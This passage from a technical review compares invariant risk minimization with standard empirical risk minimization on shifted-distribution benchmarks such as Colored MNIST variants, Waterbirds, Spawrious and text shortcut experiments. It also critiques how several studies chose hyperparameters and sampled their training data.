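- Covariate shift: the label is always the correct class of the digit. The colour is random, but whether an image enters the dataset depends on whether its colour agrees with its label.
- Anticausal: this is the original version, where random noise flips 25% of the labels and the colour then follows the noisy label.
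- Confounded: the colour follows the noise instead of the label, so it indicates whether the label has been flipped.
- Hybrid: the colour follows the noisy label with probability 0.8 and the noise otherwise.

All four have two training environments and a target environment in which the usual relationship between colour and label is reversed. The table gives test errors for 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 training examples.

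| Version | Perfect digit reader | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0% | 47%; 16%; 8% | 43%; 15%; 10% |
| Anticausal | 25% | 78%; 75%; 72% | 77%; 60%; 33% |
| Confounded | 25% | 65%; 67%; 68% | 66%; 59%; 45% |
| Hybrid | 25% | 65%; 62%; 60% | 67%; 51%; 33% |

Colour and label agree in 90%, 80% and 10% of cases in both of the first two versions. Yet under covariate shift, ERM's error falls to 8% with enough data, because the digit determines the label and colour adds no further information. A reversed correlation alone therefore does not give IRM an advantage. The invariant features must also leave part of the label unexplained, so that a shortcut such as colour improves predictions in training.

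In the confounded version, the colour alone carries no information about the label, because flips are equally common in both classes. A network has to combine the colour with the digit to undo the flips. This rule gets 85% of the training labels right but only 10% of the target labels. ERM's error of 68% suggests that its network learned the rule only partly, and IRM's error of 45% suggests that IRM only partly removed the network's reliance on it. Ahuja and colleagues suspect that removing correlations from a hidden common cause takes more data. In a regression version with ten inputs, IRM's advantage under confounding disappeared with more data, because ERM's bias was very small.

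Two details of the training favour IRM. Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty weight λ using held-out source data, but they considered only four values between 10,000 and 100,000, so they could not choose to turn the penalty off. They also trained IRM for 1,000 steps and ERM for about 118,000, to make sure ERM converged.

The supplement to their paper offers two explanations for the DomainBed results. First, people labelled most of those images by looking at them, so the datasets probably resemble the covariate-shift version. Second, the invariance condition applies only to feature values that the environments share, and the features of a photograph of a bird and a sketch of one may hardly overlap.

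### How far apart the training environments are

Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that ERM gets good results because it approaches the invariant predictor by itself if the training environments differ enough. They trained on Colored MNIST with a colour-flip rate of 0.1 in one environment and either 0.2 or 0.5 in the other, and tested at 0.9.

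| Method | Target accuracy, training rates 0.1 and 0.2 | Target accuracy, training rates 0.1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| IRM | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Both methods did much better with the more different pair. But raising the second rate from 0.2 to 0.5 also lowers the colour's accuracy in the pooled data from 85% to 70%, below the digit's 75%. The best rule on the pooled data therefore changes from following the colour to following the digit, and this alone could explain ERM's gain. Zheng and Teng also increased the difference between the two rates in steps from 0.1 to 0.55, and ERM's target accuracy rose from 28% to 56%. The average rate rose at every step too, so this gain could come from either the larger difference or the colour's lower average accuracy.

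Their regression example has the same problem. The inputs are a cause of the label and an effect of it, and the noise in the label always has variance 1. The noise in the effect has variance 1, 2 and 3 in three environments, or 1 to 30 in thirty. With unlimited data, pooled least squares gives the effect a weight of

1 / (1 + average noise variance in the effect),

which is 0.33 for three environments and 0.06 for thirty. But thirty identical environments with a noise variance of 15.5 would also give 0.06, with no shift at all. ERM ignores the environment labels, so differences between environments matter to it only through the pooled distribution. Zheng and Teng's general theorem doesn't rescue the argument. It puts an upper limit on the errors of any estimate whatsoever, which can't be true of an estimate that ignores the data and is always wrong.

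For IRM, the difference between training environments should matter. Grunenwald and colleagues tested this on text. They widened the gap between two training environments in how often the shortcut agreed with the label, while keeping the average agreement at 85%. This left the pooled data distribution unchanged, so ERM had nothing new to learn from. IRM began to discard the shortcut at small gaps, and its target accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened.

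Zheng and Teng also measured how much each network depended on colour by swapping the colours of the test images and changing nothing else. At a flip rate of 0.1, after training on rates 0.1 and 0.5, the swap lowered ERM's accuracy from 76% to 44% and IRM's from 64% to 54%. After training on 0.1 and 0.2, it lowered ERM's from 84% to 29% and IRM's from 85% to 18%, so the IRM network depended on colour more than the ERM network did.

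A colour swap requires knowing the shortcut and being able to edit it. Tang and Liu proposed a score that requires neither. It compares a predictor's average output in one environment with its average output in another, after reweighting the second environment's inputs to resemble the first's. But with exact weights, the two averages agree for any fixed predictor, invariant or not, so the estimated score reflects only sampling error and errors in the weights.

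### IRM as a baseline on newer image tests

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, used IRM as a baseline for their own method, which trains a second network to predict the background and penalises the main network for relying on the same regions of the image. They tested on Colored MNIST, on the bird photographs of Waterbirds, and on Spawrious, which has synthetic pictures of dog breeds whose backgrounds change between training and test. In each table cell, the first figure is the average accuracy and the second is the accuracy on the combination of label and background (or colour) where accuracy was lowest. The last column gives results for a method that matches feature distributions between environments.

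| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Distribution matching (MMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 33%; 25% | 65%; 65% | 65%; 62% |
| Waterbirds | 63%; 24% | 89%; 84% | 91%; 86% |
| Spawrious, easy | 91%; 84% | 93%; 86% | 93%; 86% |
| Spawrious, hard | 77%; 55% | 65%; 35% | 77%; 54% |

IRM scored well above ERM on Waterbirds, but the two were also trained on differently sampled data. ERM used examples drawn at random, whereas IRM and the matching methods used equal numbers from every environment. With this balanced sampling, five methods with quite different penalties all reached between 84% and 86% accuracy on the worst group, which suggests that the sampling explains much of the improvement over ERM. A fairer comparison would train ERM with the same sampling.

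On the hard version of Spawrious, IRM fell 20 points behind ERM on the worst group. Distribution matching used the same sampling as IRM and came within a point of ERM, so sampling cannot explain the gap, and IRM's penalty seems to have caused it. Medina and colleagues' method reached 82% accuracy on average and 66% on the worst group, but unlike IRM, it needs a background label for every training image.

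Their choice of checkpoints also favours methods that do well on rare groups. They kept the checkpoint with the highest mean of average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, so they needed group labels for the validation data as well.

### Refitting the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have features that describe the animal. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2023). They trained networks by ERM, froze all but the last layer, and refitted that layer on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. This restored much of the accuracy on examples that contradict the shortcut. Johansson and colleagues' results with refitted digit networks, discussed earlier, are consistent with this.

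The two-bit model shows why the choice of refitting data matters. Suppose Φ returns both the colour and the digit class, which agrees with the label 75% of the time. A logistic classifier then weights each feature by its log-odds of agreeing with the label.

| Data used to refit the classifier | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Accuracy in the reversed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data (colour agrees 85% of the time) | 1.10 | 1.73 | 10% |
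| Balanced data (colour agrees 50% of the time) | 1.10 | 0 | 75% |
| Target data (colour agrees 10% of the time) | 1.10 | −2.20 | 90% |

The feature map is the same in all three rows. Refitting on more source data does not change the classifier, which was already the best one for that data. Refitting on balanced data gives the invariant predictor, but whoever balances the data has to know that colour is the shortcut and label it. Medina and colleagues also class this method as one that needs group labels.

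Refitting the classifier on target data gives the highest accuracy, because the classifier learns to use colour in the opposite way. A high score after refitting therefore supports only the weak form of the shared-feature assumption, which allows a new classifier in each environment. It does not show that the features are invariant, and it is no evidence that a learner could pick out the invariant features from source data alone. Refitting also cannot recover anything that Φ has discarded.

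If ERM already produces the useful features, the remaining task is to choose weights for a few hundred of them, a far smaller problem than learning a feature map from pixels. IRM's penalty can also be applied to this smaller problem, using environment labels instead of the balanced data used in refitting.

### Shortcuts in text

Grunenwald and colleagues kept the language model DistilBERT frozen and trained a linear classifier on top of it twice, once with ERM and once with IRMv1. Interpretability researchers call such a classifier a probe.

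In 2021, Dranker, He and Belinkov tested IRM on judging whether one sentence follows from another. According to a summary by Grunenwald and colleagues, IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, but did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

Grunenwald and colleagues built their environments in the second way. They created three kinds of shortcut:

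- Label-generated: a neutral word such as "moon" or "sun", inserted throughout the text, agrees with the label in 70% of texts in one training environment and 90% in the other.
- Confounding: a hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word.
- Selection: no word is added, but the choice of texts creates a correlation, for example between a book review's star rating and whether readers found it helpful.

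All three shortcuts are reversed in the target. The table gives target accuracy for ERM and IRM.

| Shortcut | Helpfulness of book reviews | Topic of news articles | Genre of film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 12%; 67% | 42%; 80% | 15%; 73% |
| Confounding | 50%; 64% | 24%; 70% | 62%; 69% |
| Selection | 54%; 72% | 76%; 84% | 21%; 70% |

IRM was ahead in all nine cases, but it scored 2 to 12 points lower on data like the training data. The film plots matter for the causal argument because Grunenwald and colleagues treat the genre as the cause of the text. They kept the classes balanced throughout so that label shift could not affect the results.

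λ = 100 was chosen from four values by accuracy in the target, so these results are comparable to the third row of the DomainBed table. The exact value mattered little for the label-generated and selection shortcuts, where every λ from 50 to 125 beat ERM on all three datasets once at least 10% of the labels were noisy.

On news topics with the label-generated shortcut and no label noise, ERM reached 81% and IRM with λ = 100 reached 73%. With 25% noise, ERM fell to 31% and IRM reached 81%. An article's text nearly determines its topic, so these results match the finding from the covariate-shift digits that ERM relies on the shortcut when the real signal leaves many labels unexplained.

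It is unsettled whether IRM outperforms ERM under confounding, because the results from Grunenwald and colleagues conflict. In the runs they used to choose λ, ERM beat IRM under confounding at every value of λ, on all three datasets and at all four noise levels. For news topics with 20% noise, for example, ERM scored 81% and IRM with λ = 100 scored 77% in these runs, whereas in the main results ERM scored 24% and IRM scored 70%.

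They also tested a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in short biographies. For ten pairs of professions, they selected biographies so that gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other and none in the target. They also flipped 25% of the training labels, because the professions were otherwise too easy to recognise for gender to matter much. Average target accuracy was 43% for ERM and 79% for IRM. The hardest pair was attorney and paralegal, where IRM raised accuracy from 8% to 47%, still slightly worse than guessing.

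The smallest gains came when the shortcut was an actor's name, which has a meaning of its own. In 5% of a set of film reviews, an actor's name was replaced, usually with Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. This pairing held for all of the altered reviews in one training environment and 85% of them in the other.

| Test reviews | ERM | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
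| No name inserted | 76% | 72% |
| Name agrees with the verdict | 87% | 73% |
| Name contradicts the verdict | 57% | 67% |
| All three together | 74% | 70% |

With λ = 10, IRM's overall accuracy was 74.5%, barely above ERM's 73.9%, and the names still had most of their effect. With λ = 100, the classifier was about five points more accurate on positive reviews with the misleading name than with no name, so it had partly reversed the shortcut instead of ignoring it. The best λ depended on how common the names were. When they appeared in 10% of reviews, λ = 10 gave the highest overall accuracy, and when they appeared in 25%, λ = 25 and λ = 50 did best.
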